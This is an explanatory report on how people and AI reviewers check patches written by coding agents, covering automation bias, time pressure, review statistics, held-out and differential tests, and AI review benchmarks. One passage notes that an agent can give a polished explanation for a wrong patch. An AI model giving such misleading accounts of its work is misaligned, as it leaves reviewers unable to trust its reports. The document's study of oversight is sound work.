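Studies of people writing code with AI help haven't shown that specialist training makes the code more secure, though security seems like the area where such training should matter most. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026), a study of developers using Google's Gemini, found that security experience had no significant effect on how secure their code was. Some participants said their experience let them spot weaknesses in the model's code. They may have been right about particular weaknesses, but their confidence isn't evidence that they caught enough of them.

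*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) asked programmers to write code that used security libraries. None of the programs was fully secure, with or without AI help, although most participants expressed confidence in theirs. Less experienced programmers judged the security of their own code less accurately, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) compared professional engineers who had learned to program before AI tools with others who had adopted the tools mid-career or always used them. An engineer's group didn't reliably predict how well they handled security.

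All three studies examined people writing code, and a specialist might do better when reviewing someone else's. *Helpful or Harmful?* comes closer to the question. It describes a planned experiment in which 60 freelance developers will fix real security flaws and the researchers will run hidden security tests on the results. But the researchers are deliberately recruiting general developers, not security experts, and the only comparison they plan to make by experience is how helpful people found the assistance. The experiment probably won't show whether security training helps people avoid a fix that leaves the flaw open.

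### People who know the code

A reviewer familiar with the code knows what the program is supposed to do, which general experience can't teach. For example, a maintainer who remembered the older bug behind Rhino's loop would have known why the deleted line was there.

Reviewers sometimes miss a bug because they don't know the field the software is for. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) uses planted bugs that each break a convention in a field outside programming. One function should mark an aircraft as due for maintenance when it reaches either its limit of flight hours or its limit of flight cycles, but the planted bug waits for both. The code runs and its `and` looks normal, so a programmer with 20 years of experience but no knowledge of aviation has no reason to object.

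The study tested AI reviewers, not people. Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as a loop that stops one step too early, in every run. Detection of bugs that depend on outside conventions ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and how obscure the convention was. A team that pairs an AI reviewer with a person may therefore benefit most from someone who knows the field, since the AI can already find many ordinary mistakes.

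None of the debugging experiments described here tests whether people who know the code catch more wrong patches. Tao and colleagues excluded such people because a good result could have come from what they already knew rather than from the patch. The students in the experiment by Eladawy and colleagues hadn't worked on the projects either. METR's maintainers did know their projects, but no outsiders judged the same patches. The argument for sending patches to people who know the code is strong, but the evidence for it is therefore indirect.

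In open-source projects, a patch from an agent often gets no visible review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular projects, and 61% had no recorded review. Agents alone reviewed another 7,625 (about 23%), and a person took part in reviewing 5,350 (about 16%). Maintainers may have read others without leaving a comment, so the share that a person read is probably higher.

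When a person takes part in the review, it may be the person who asked the agent for the change. According to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a paper on how projects handle agents' pull requests, earlier research found that people were often steering the agent, not reviewing its code independently. It helps that this person knows what they wanted, but if they misunderstood the bug, the patch may reflect the same misunderstanding, and they are badly placed to notice.

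A senior colleague's name on an agent's patch may also make other reviewers too lenient. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, respondents said that with AI-written pull requests they weigh the prompter's expertise more heavily than the usual signs of who the author is, but that expertise is only a rough guide to whether the patch is right. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) reports an experiment in which reviewers rated the same code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when its supposed author was junior. Telling them that the author had used AI made no such difference. Senior and junior reviewers had much the same bias, so assigning a senior reviewer doesn't remove it. The experiment measured ratings, not whether reviewers missed more bugs under a senior name.

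### Matching the reviewer to the patch

| Patch | Reviewer | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Small fix where the intended behaviour is written down | Any developer fluent in the language | Moderate evidence that fluency helps people fix bugs, little that it helps them notice wrong patches |
| Deletes code, or changes a condition or a method that other code uses | Someone who has worked on that code | Good examples, but no direct comparison with outsiders |
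| Depends on a rule from outside the program, such as tax or aircraft maintenance | Someone who knows the rule, with a programmer if they don't read code | Examples tested only on AI reviewers |
| Fixes a security flaw | Someone who knows the code, and someone able to look for a new exploit | Strong evidence that such patches often leave a gap, none that training helps reviewers find it |
| Written in a language the team rarely uses | Someone fluent in it, even from another team | Indirect, from beginners who misread unfamiliar code |

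A beginner should not be the only reviewer of any of these patches. The evidence for this is good for students who have taken one course but weak for junior professionals, who may be capable of reviewing a small fix. The person who prompted the agent shouldn't be the only reviewer either, even if they are skilled, because they aren't independent.

Some patches change code that nobody on the team knows any more. If the reviewer can't work out the code's purpose from old changes and bug reports, the patch stays undecided, and the reviewer's seniority is no reason to approve it.

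## Allowing time and attention for the review

A reviewer who knows the code can still approve a wrong patch after only glancing at the passing tests. Psychologists use the term *automation bias* for the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of checking for oneself. It leads to errors of commission, where a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the system raised no alarm. A reviewer who approves an overfitting patch can make both errors, accepting the tool's wrong fix and not looking for untested inputs that break it because no test failed.

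### Why people stop checking

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments on automation bias in aviation and medicine, explains the bias mainly through attention. People become complacent about an automated system when manual tasks compete for their attention. Many code reviewers are in this position, because they have their own code to write and a queue of other people's to review. Experts become complacent as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't overcome the complacency. The paper also concludes that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals.

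People also have little reason to check a tool that is usually right. Suppose a careful review takes 30 minutes and always finds any error. If 30% of patches are wrong, the reviewer finds a wrong one every 100 minutes on average. If 5% are wrong, finding one takes ten hours. A reviewer who finds nothing in patch after patch may start to look less carefully without deciding to.

Better agents could therefore make reviewers worse at catching wrong patches, though reviewers may still approve fewer of them overall. If 30 patches in 100 are wrong and reviewers approve 30% of those, they let through 9. If only 5 are wrong, reviewers could approve 80% of them and let through 4.

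*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues on how far people will follow a suggestion. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong, or 30%, the same as the starting guess for patches.

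| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but very experienced radiologists still got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Some of the gap between the columns comes from correct suggestions helping, so the table doesn't show how much worse a wrong suggestion is than no suggestion. All the radiologists saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much that run mattered.

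### An experiment with a countdown

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of a deadline by giving the same 28 pathologists, trainees and other pathology staff similar tasks with and without one. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images of tissue. This estimate matters because some genetic tests aren't reliable on a sample with too few tumour cells. For one common kind of sequencing, the threshold is 25%.

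The participants made estimates for 20 images on their own. Two weeks later they did the same images again with predictions from a real AI system, which was very accurate on about half of the images and often wrong on the rest. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

Rosbach and colleagues counted a case as automation bias if a participant working alone gave an estimate on the correct side of the 25% threshold, then switched to the wrong side after seeing an AI estimate that was also on the wrong side. Suppose 20% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, and a pathologist working alone estimates 20%. After seeing the AI's estimate of 40%, the pathologist changes the answer to 35%. This counts as automation bias because the pathologist's estimate is now above 25%, so the patient's sample would be sent for a test whose result can't be trusted.

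| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error working alone (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with the AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Reliance on the AI (0 to 1) | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Correct judgments overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases | 19.4 | 27.8 |

The AI made the participants more accurate on average (p < 0.01). The countdown made them less accurate when they worked alone (p = 0.045, one-sided test), but they gave up a correct judgment in just under 7% of estimates with or without it. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier medical studies, which Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed in 2012, found rates of 6 to 11%.

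The 7% is a share of all the estimates made with the AI, including those where the AI was right and those where the participant had already been wrong without it. A false acceptance rate for patches counts only the wrong suggestions, so it would be higher on the same data. The 7% therefore doesn't conflict with the 76% of wrong patches that students failed to recognise in Zhang and colleagues' debugging experiment. Participants followed the AI from the correct side of the threshold to the wrong side 38 times, and from the wrong side to the correct side 29 times.

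Rosbach and colleagues conclude that the countdown made automation bias more severe, because the overturned estimates were further from the truth. But there were only 19 such cases in each condition, and they didn't test the difference. A rough t-test on their published averages and spreads gives a p-value of about 0.2, so the difference could easily be chance. The sample is also too small to rule out an effect on how often the bias occurs. Even if every estimate were independent, the data would fit a rise or fall of about four percentage points.

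The increase in reliance has stronger statistical support (p < 0.01), but the measure is imperfect. It is 0 if a participant repeats the first estimate and 1 if the participant adopts the AI's. Otherwise, it compares how far the estimate moved with how far it remains from the AI's. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stuck on Suggestions* that this kind of measure ignores direction, so someone who moves away from the AI's answer also scores above 0. If hurrying makes people less consistent, their score will rise even if they trust the AI no more than before.

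The 2026 paper reanalyses the experiment with a model that treats each final estimate as a weighted mix of the participant's first estimate and the AI's. The two estimates had nearly equal weight, and the AI's weight grew under the countdown. People with more professional experience relied on the AI less. The reanalysis supports the earlier finding, but it uses data from the same 28 people. Other experiments on time pressure had conflicting results, and people relied on automation more in one and less in another.

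A deadline could affect patch reviewers more or less than it affected the pathologists. Pathologists normally estimate tumour cells at a glance, so ten seconds is tight but not unreasonable. Reviewing a patch takes several steps, and a hurried reviewer can skip one entirely, such as running the program or reading the code that calls the changed method. The pathologists had also made their own estimate of each image, while a reviewer often has no fix of their own to compare with the patch. However, a reviewer can run the patched code and see it fail, which a pathologist can't do with an estimate. Rosbach and colleagues add that real pathologists face a pile of specimens rather than a time limit on each one, as do reviewers with a queue of pull requests.

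### Time pressure on people who review code

None of the experiments with overfitting patches by Tao, Zhang, Eladawy, Liang and their colleagues gave one group less time than another to review the same patches. They therefore don't show how much a deadline raises the false acceptance rate, and the 7% from pathology is not a substitute. Time may have mattered in the experiment where students judged a language model's programs. The students used more than nine of their ten minutes on average, so the limit probably stopped some of them from doing more checks, but the experiment didn't test a longer limit.

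Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, watched developers at work instead of setting them tasks with known answers. Seven students and seven professionals each spent an hour on their own project or an open-source one, using a language model and thinking aloud. The researchers split the sessions into 2,013 actions, such as reading code, editing it or adopting a suggestion. They checked each action against 15 categories of cognitive bias and labelled 48.8% of them biased.

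Actions that involved the model were biased more often than the others. The size of the difference is unclear, because the paper gives 56.4% both as the share of model-related actions that were biased and as the share of biased actions that were model-related. Of the 808 model-related actions, about 456 were biased under the first reading and about 554 under the second. The most common categories among them were what Zhou and colleagues call "instant gratification" (19.3%) and "suggester preference" (12.6%).

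These labels don't show that the developers made mistakes. The 15 categories cover 90 biases, so it isn't surprising that many actions matched one. Zhou and colleagues measured harm by whether developers later undid or discarded what they had done, not by whether the code was correct. The developers were also writing code, not reviewing it. The study is a good reason to suspect that people judge a model's suggestions hastily, but it can't show how a deadline affects this.

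Surveys can at least show whether reviewers feel hurried. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers with heavy review loads at a large software company, then surveyed 2,590 others in July and August 2026. The typical respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week reviewing. The developers described pressure to be productive, larger and more numerous pull requests, and code authors who took too little care with their own changes. They said this led to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews.

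Only 9% of the people invited took part, and those with complaints may have been more likely to answer. Newman and colleagues also didn't measure how many errors the reviewers missed. But their respondents review code for a living, unlike the students in most of the experiments.

AI has also changed what reviewers look for. In the survey, 71% said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Reviewers who ask about intent are better placed to notice that an agent has misunderstood the bug report. But they may be less likely to notice a small mistake in the code, such as the one in the Lang-43 patches, which put a correct line just outside the condition it belonged in. Some interviewees trusted AI reviewers to catch such mistakes.

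People who used AI reviewers had no less difficulty keeping up with reviews. The tools may still save time, since people with the longest queues may be the most likely to use them. But a team can't assume that an AI reviewer will solve the problem of too many patches.

### What the review records show

Sixty-one percent of agents' pull requests had no recorded review by a person or a machine. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, misquote this figure as the share without recorded human review. That share is 84%, because AI agents alone reviewed many of the rest.

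How much human attention a pull request gets seems to depend much more on the project than on whether an agent or a person wrote it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* also compares agents' and people's pull requests within the same projects. A person took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the human ones. In those projects, 29% of the agents' pull requests had no recorded review, compared with 35% of the human ones. In the projects outside this comparison, the figure for agents works out at about 74%. Some of those projects may have only one active developer, and so nobody else to review the changes.

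People commented differently in those reviews. About 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on human pull requests. Comments classed as human review averaged about 0.74 per human pull request and 0.43 per agent pull request. This class includes remarks such as "lgtm" ("looks good to me") and "thanks", so it isn't a count of careful reviews.

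Merging without human review may also have become less common. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) followed merged pull requests in projects over time. In mid-2025, more than half of those by agents had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human pull requests. The paper cites another study that found oversight weakening, with individual reviewers approving more and commenting less over time. Both could be true if more people review agents' patches but each reviews less thoroughly.

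The result also depends on who counts as a reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues report that 40.1% of agents' pull requests were examined only by the developer who had invoked the agent. Agents' pull requests get more independent review than human ones if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as an author checking their own work.

Agents' pull requests are also merged quickly, several times faster than human ones according to Agarwal and colleagues. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite research in which they finish within minutes to hours. This may be partly because agents' changes tend to be smaller. A short time to merge limits how long anyone could have studied the finished patch, but whoever merged it may have watched the agent write it. A long time to merge is even weaker evidence of how closely the patch was reviewed, because a patch can wait a week and then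 get two minutes of attention.

If a pull request has no recorded review, a maintainer may have read it closely and merged it without comment, nobody may have read it, or it may never have been merged. When a team finds a wrong patch, it can tell whether anyone checked it only if reviewers wrote down what they checked.

### Smaller patches and fewer interruptions

Large patches take more attention, and reviewers who run out of it find fewer defects. Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier research showing that the size of a change and the number of places it touches affect reviewers' workload and how well they detect defects. Developers in Newman and colleagues' study also named size as a burden. Neither source gives a safe number of lines for a machine-generated patch.

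A team can ask the agent for the smallest change that fixes the bug and leave any tidying for a separate pull request. This should reduce reading time and prevent some errors, since more than a third of the certainly wrong patches in one re-check of SWE-bench were wrong because of changes the fix didn't need. However, the team will have more pull requests to open and track. Splitting one fix into several parts can also hide an error that appears only when the parts run together, so a fix that has to work as a whole should stay in one pull request.

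A reviewer can also set aside time to do nothing but review. This suggestion is based on the human-factors finding that complacency appears when other work competes for attention, not on a trial with code. Patch authors wait longer for an answer as a result. We can't tell from that research how many patches a person can review in one sitting before their attention fades.

### A limit on the queue

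Limiting the number of reviews gives the reviewer enough time for each patch but delays the others. Suppose a reviewer has eight hours a week for reviewing and receives 40 patches, 30% of them wrong. The reviewer could spend 30 minutes on each of 16 patches or 12 minutes on each of all 40. Suppose also that the reviewer approves 30% of the wrong patches at the slower pace and 50% at the faster one, and rejects 10% of the correct ones at either pace. These rates are only for illustration, since nobody has measured how they change with review time.

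| | Patches reviewed | Correct patches approved | Wrong patches approved | Wrong share of approved patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes each | 16 | 10.1 | 1.4 | 12.5% |
| 12 minutes each | 40 | 25.2 | 6.0 | 19.2% |

Hurrying gets about 15 more correct patches merged and 4.6 more wrong ones, or roughly three extra correct patches for each extra wrong one. That might be acceptable for spelling fixes in a help page but not for code that handles payments. A limit therefore makes most sense for patches that could do serious damage.

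The other 24 patches are still waiting. If 40 more arrive the next week, the queue keeps growing, so the team has to find more reviewers, close some patches unread or have the agents submit fewer. Several open-source projects already restrict what enters the queue. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a study of the 1,000 GitHub projects with the most stars, which found that 118 had a policy on AI contributions. About three quarters of those policies required a person to be involved.

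The same paper reports a survey of 239 practitioners, who said their willingness to review an AI-written pull request depended on a limited scope, a reason that fits the project, evidence beyond the automatic tests, and a person who would answer questions and look after the code after the merge. A team can send back a patch that lacks these before anyone studies it. The survey didn't measure whether these conditions lead to fewer wrong merges. An agent can also produce a polished explanation for a wrong patch, so a person should check the evidence before it is submitted. Strict entry rules will turn away some correct patches too, especially from newcomers who don't know what the project expects.

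### Writing down a judgment first

Before reviewers open the diff, a team can require them to write down the cause of the bug, one input whose result should change, and one whose result should stay the same. This makes reading the diff late a step that other people can see, instead of only advice.

The evidence for writing down a judgment first is mixed. In a study by Rosbach and colleagues, all the pathologists made their own estimates before they saw the AI's, and the AI's number still carried almost as much weight as theirs. But the researchers left a two-week gap to let them forget their first answers, so the study isn't a fair test of a note written five minutes earlier.

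*Check the box!*, a paper on automation bias in hiring, describes two flight simulations in which the bias was reduced. In one, people who were told about automation bias and urged to verify the system did better than people who weren't. In the other, people who were responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. The first result seems to conflict with the 2010 review's conclusion that instructions can't prevent the bias, but an instruction could reduce it without preventing it. Writing a judgment gives the reviewer a reason to check the patch and makes them accountable for the decision.

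The simulations give less support for adding a second reviewer, because crews who decided together were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. Two reviewers who write their judgments separately, before either sees the other's approval, might do better, but the simulations didn't test that. Separate reviews would also double the reviewing time.

If each note takes five minutes to write, the notes for 16 patches a week take 80 minutes, a sixth of the eight hours. A team short of time can require notes only for patches that delete code, change a condition or alter a method that other code uses. Reviewers under pressure will also be tempted to copy the agent's description of the bug, so the team should ask for something that isn't in the description, such as the result of an input that the reviewer chose and ran.

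## Checking a patch beyond the project's own tests

A reviewer who writes down an expected result still has to run the program to check it, and people who choose their own inputs tend to pick easy ones, as students did when judging a language model's programs. Other checks supply harder inputs or a second opinion. Each relies on a source for the right answer, such as the bug report, the old program, a trusted fix or a model's judgment, and is only as reliable as that source.

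### Tests that the agent hasn't seen

An agent can't fit its patch to a test it has never seen. Someone who hasn't read the patch writes these held-out tests from the bug report, covering the reported input, a few similar inputs and one or two things that should stay the same. They first run the tests on the old code, where the tests for the bug should fail and the others should pass. If a test for the bug passes there, it doesn't exercise the bug and needs rewriting. Once the tests give the expected results on the old code, they run them on the patched code.

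If the patch fails, the team has to be careful what it tells the agent. Wu and colleagues treat a final check as separate from the repair only if the agent saw neither the tests nor their results while choosing a patch. A reviewer can describe the faulty behaviour in words and write a new test for the next attempt. Held-out tests written by the same model are a weaker check, because the model may repeat its misreading of the bug report when it writes them.

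Held-out tests miss any case that their author didn't think of, and they also reject some good patches. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) started with 60 agent patches for Django that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests but failed the stronger tests that Yu and colleagues added, and 30 patches that had passed both. They rechecked all 90 labels against written rules. Eight of the 60 patches that had failed the stronger tests were correct. Seven had failed because the test checked a detail that wasn't in the issue, such as the name of a helper function or the wording of a message, and the eighth because the test was broken. Three of the 30 patches that had passed both sets of tests were wrong.

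The strengthened tests reject about 17% of the Django patches that pass the original ones. If the rates in this small sample hold for the rest, the tests reject roughly 3% of correct patches. Shen and colleagues also used a language model as a judge, and it classified 32 of the other 52 failures as involving behaviour that the issue didn't require. If all 32 of those patches were also correct, the figure could rise to about 13%. Nobody has checked the model's judgments by hand.

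A team can avoid most of these false rejections by testing what a user or another part of the program would see. A test should check the exact text of an error message, or call an internal function by name, only if the bug report asks for that text or function.

### Comparing two versions of the program

Software can generate thousands of inputs, but not the correct result for each one. Comparison testing (also called differential testing) avoids this problem by running two versions of a program on the same inputs and listing where the results differ.

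Ye and colleagues measured how well generated tests can check a patch against a trusted fix. For each bug, two test generators called the developers' fixed code with many inputs and recorded its results as the expected ones. Each generator ran 30 times with different random choices. The researchers then ran the new tests three times on the fixed code and discarded any that failed at least once, a little over 2% of them. These tests were *flaky*, meaning they could give different results on the same code, so their failures would not show that a patch behaved differently from the fix. The researchers ran the remaining tests on the machine-made patches and counted a different value, a missing or unexpected error, or a timeout as a difference.

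The tests caught 274 of the 381 patches (72%) that people had judged overfitting. They also raised six false alarms, which Ye and colleagues report as a false positive rate of 2.3%. That rate is misleadingly low for most uses because it counts patches identical to the developers' fix, which couldn't fail the tests. Among the 87 correct patches that differed from the fix, the rate is about 7%. Half of the false alarms came from optimizations or flaws in the developers' fix.

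Generating the tests took more than 87% of the computing time. Existing tests, which other researchers had generated years earlier for the same bugs, caught 219 of the 381 patches. A team could likewise keep the tests generated for a module and run them on each later patch. The generators did worst on a project where most methods were private and the inputs had a complicated structure.

With a new bug there is usually no trusted fix to compare the patch against. There may be one if the team is copying a fix to an older release or another program already does the same job. Otherwise the reviewer can compare the patched program with the old one. Ye and colleagues avoided this because the old program contains the bug, so some of its results are wrong. The comparison still works if the reviewer investigates each difference instead of counting it as a failure.

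Here is an invented example. This Python function writes a whole number in another base, such as base 16, where the letters A to F stand for 10 to 15:

```python
def to_base(num, base):
    digits = ""
    while num > 0:
        digits = "0123456789ABCDEF"[num % base] + digits
        num = num // base
    return digits
```

A bug report complains that `to_base(0, 16)` returns an empty string instead of `0`. An agent changes the last line:

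```python
    return digits or "0"
```

The function now returns `"0"` whenever `digits` is empty. The project's tests and a new test for zero all pass, and many reviewers would approve the one-line diff.

The reviewer runs both versions on every whole number from −300 to 300 in base 16. The results differ for zero and all 300 negative numbers, 301 inputs in total. The bug report explains only one of those differences. The reviewer can also check the base 16 results against Python's built-in `format` function, which does the same conversion.

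| Input | Old version | Patched version | Python's `format(num, "X")` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 255 | `FF` | `FF` | `FF` |
| 26 | `1A` | `1A` | `1A` |
| 0 | (empty) | `0` | `0` |
| −5 | (empty) | `0` | `-5` |
| −255 | (empty) | `0` | `-FF` |

Both versions are wrong on negative numbers, but the patched one is worse because it gives a zero, which looks like a real value. Someone reading a report would probably notice the blank that the original gives.

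The comparison doesn't show whether the difference matters. If the rest of the program only ever converts counts, which can't be negative, the patch is fine. If some caller passes a temperature or an account balance, the patch hides an error. Someone has to check the callers or ask a person who knows them. Wu and colleagues say that a difference is strongest as evidence when the program is supposed to handle the input and the right result follows from the requirement. The agent that wrote the patch can help search for callers, but it shouldn't decide which result is right.

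The choice of inputs also matters. If the reviewer had tried just the numbers from 0 to 600, the only difference would have been the intended one, and the patch would have looked correct.

If nobody knows the requirement, many differences will stay unresolved, as they did for most of the suspicious SWE-bench patches that researchers inspected by hand.

### Attacking a security patch again

A security patch that blocks the exploit in the original report may still let another through, as the experiment by Iranmanesh and colleagues showed. A tester therefore needs variants, which are different inputs that exploit the same flaw.

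The tester first confirms that the original exploit works on the old program and fails on the patched one. The tester then writes one sentence saying what an attacker must never be able to do, such as "write a file outside the chosen folder". New exploits should be based on that sentence rather than on the original exploit. They can use other values, other formats, and other routes by which outside data reaches the same code. Each should work on the old program, because otherwise its failure on the patched one is not evidence that the patch works.

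The tester also has to check that the program still works normally, including on harmless inputs that look a little like the attack. A patch that refuses every archive would stop malicious archives but make the program useless. A good test for the folder example is an archive whose file names are unusual but allowed.

There is no reliable figure for how often testing with exploit variants leads to rejecting a good patch. It is probably rare, because a working exploit is strong evidence that the code is still vulnerable. But a variant can succeed through a separate flaw that the patch was never meant to fix. The patch may then be acceptable, and the team has a second bug to fix. Testing with variants also misses any attack route the tester didn't consider.

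### Tools that predict whether a patch is correct

Some tools assess a patch without a trusted fix or a human reviewer. Static checkers look only at the code, for instance how similar the patch is to the code it replaces or whether it deletes a whole block. Dynamic checkers run the program. PATCH-SIM compares how the tests execute, and Opad looks for crashes and memory errors. Learned classifiers train on patches that people have labelled correct or wrong.

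These tools take few resources to run, and their published scores can look impressive. ComPass, the learned classifier by Zhang and colleagues, is a general language model trained first to recognise code that means the same after rewriting, such as a `for` loop turned into a `while` loop, and then on labelled patches. It labelled 88.35% of 2,274 patches from Defects4J correctly. Its other published scores imply that it mislabelled about 11 or 12% of the correct patches and a similar share of the wrong ones. Ye and colleagues cite a figure of 8.25% for the share of correct, human-written patches that PATCH-SIM rejects.

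Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Attention*, argue that scores like these come from collections that are too easy. Most repair tools stop at the first patch that passes the tests, or discard unlikely candidates before testing them, so many wrong patches never get into the collections. They ran PraPR, which is fast enough to try every edit it knows, on hundreds of Defects4J bugs and got 1,988 plausible patches. Two people compared each patch with the developers' fix, with a third settling disagreements, and found only 83 correct.

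Existing checkers did worse on this collection. Static checkers relied on correct patches resembling the original code more than wrong ones do, which was no longer true. Learned classifiers were overfitted to the older collections. Dynamic checkers mostly kept their overall performance but did substantially worse on patches with more complicated changes. A newer type of checker, which uses a language model to score how natural the code looks, clearly beat the older static ones.

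Even a classifier that kept its accuracy could pass mostly wrong patches when so few are correct. If it mislabeled 11.5% of the correct patches and 11.5% of the wrong ones, roughly ComPass's rate, it would pass about 73 correct and 219 wrong patches out of the 1,988, so three out of four patches it passed would be wrong. Accuracy is a misleading measure here, because a tool that rejected every patch would be right 96% of the time.

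If 30 of 100 patches were wrong, the same classifier would pass about 62 correct patches and 3 or 4 wrong ones, and discard 8 correct ones, which would make it a very useful filter. But ComPass and the checkers in the 2022 study were judged on repair tools' patches for Java bugs, and PraPR changes a single line at a time. Agents' patches are often larger, and the dynamic checkers failed on larger changes. Until a team has tried a classifier on its own labelled patches, it should use the score only to choose which of many candidate patches to review first.

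### AI reviewers

Many teams now have a second language model review each patch before a person does. Shen and colleagues used their 90 Django patches to test how often such a reviewer passes a wrong patch. All 90 had passed the original SWE-bench Verified tests, but after the relabelling, 55 were labelled wrong and 35 correct.

The reviewers were three of Anthropic's models, from the largest to the smallest: Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Each reviewed every patch once at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers, for a total of 810 reviews. The model had the issue text and the project's code with the patch applied. It could run commands and write its own tests, but it had no internet access and couldn't see the official fix or the stronger tests. It was told to fail a patch only for an unmet requirement or a defect that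 mattered, not for style.

| Model | Effort | Wrong patches passed (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 37 (67%) | 2 | $0.044 |
| | Medium | 26 (47%) | 2 | $0.095 |
| | High | 25 (45%) | 2 | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 36 (65%) | 2 | $0.023 |
| | Medium | 33 (60%) | 3 | $0.027 |
| | High | 27 (49%) | 3 | $0.047 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 43 (78%) | 2 | $0.002 |
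| | Medium | 35 (64%) | 7 | $0.004 |
| | High | 28 (51%) | 4 | $0.008 |

No setting caught much more than half of the wrong patches. More effort helped, and for Opus nearly all of the gain came between low and medium. At low effort, Opus answered without reasoning first in 18 of its 90 reviews. It approved the patch in all 18, and six of those patches were wrong.

The AI reviewer is worth its ten cents even though it passes half of the wrong patches. If 30% of incoming patches are wrong, about 18% of the patches that Opus passes at medium effort will be wrong. Adding a second model from the same family helps less. Opus at medium effort rejected 29 of the wrong patches and Haiku at high effort rejected 27, but 22 of these were the same patches, so together they caught 34.

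Of the 290 reviews that passed a wrong patch, 111 still named the defect that the failing test checks, and another 64 named part of it. At high effort, Haiku passed 28 wrong patches and named the defect in 16 of those reviews. A team that acts only on the verdict loses this information, so someone should also read the comments on passed patches. Shen and colleagues didn't count how often passing reviews of correct patches raised similar concerns, so it is unclear how much reading that would take. Language models also judged whether each review named the defect, and no person checked their judgments.

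Naming a defect and passing the patch may sometimes be reasonable. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the model that judged the issues decided that the issue didn't require the behaviour the patch got wrong. Without those patches, high effort is no longer clearly better than low. Only 6 of the wrong patches broke something the issue plainly required, and Opus at medium or high effort passed just one of them. Six patches are far too few for an estimate, but the true miss rate for clear-cut errors may be much lower than 45%.

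Two more things limit how far these results apply to other projects. First, many of the official fixes were apparently in Opus's training data. Given only the issue text, it reproduced every new line of the fix for 38 of 67 issues. At medium effort, it approved 64% of the wrong patches for issues whose fixes it had fully memorized and 27% for those it had partly memorized. It may have approved patches that looked like the memorized fix, though those issues may also have been harder to review. Second, two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that runs an AI review before every push. That gave them a reason to want good results, though the results they published are not especially favorable to such tools.

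AI reviewers look better when they are judged only on whether they find a bug. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects. Each pull request contained a bug that a person later confirmed. A reviewer based on Claude Opus 5 did best, naming the bug in its top five comments in 71.9% of cases, compared with 47.7% for a model released five months earlier. The best reviewer also found 64.2% of the bugs that people noticed only after the merge, which human reviewers had presumably missed.

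An AI reviewer that flags a bug in its top five comments hasn't necessarily rejected the patch, and the benchmark doesn't penalize false alarms. The reviewers also did worse on larger or more mixed changes and on bug fixes, the kind of change that matters here. On a company's private code, performance fell by up to 25.5%, partly because more of the bugs depended on context outside the diff. The reviewers spent most of their time reading and rarely ran anything. A prompt that encouraged them to explore more improved detection by up to 5.8% and cost about 10% more, while using several agents at once improved it less and cost over five times as much.

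### What an AI review does to the human one

Reading an AI review first may change how a person reviews code. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested this with 29 developers who had an average of 11 years' programming experience. The developers reviewed small Java or Python programs in which the researchers had planted faults ranging from misleading comments to logic errors. They had no help with some programs, a GPT-4 review for others, and for the rest a review listing every planted fault, which the researchers had written but said was machine-generated. Each condition produced 24 reviews.

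Developers reported an average of 11.8 problems with the GPT-4 review, compared with 7.7 without it, but the median developer found half of the planted faults either way. Two outside developers rated the severity of the problems from 1 to 3. The planted faults averaged 2.2 and the extra problems from GPT-4 averaged 1.6, so the AI mostly added minor points to the reviews. One serious fault missing from its review was in a number converter, which used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers.

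The AI reviews seem to have changed where the developers looked. GPT-4's comments covered 42% of the planted faults on average, and the developers found barely any others. As a group, they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for those who worked without AI reviews. They kept most of GPT-4's comments and looked at the code around them rather than elsewhere.

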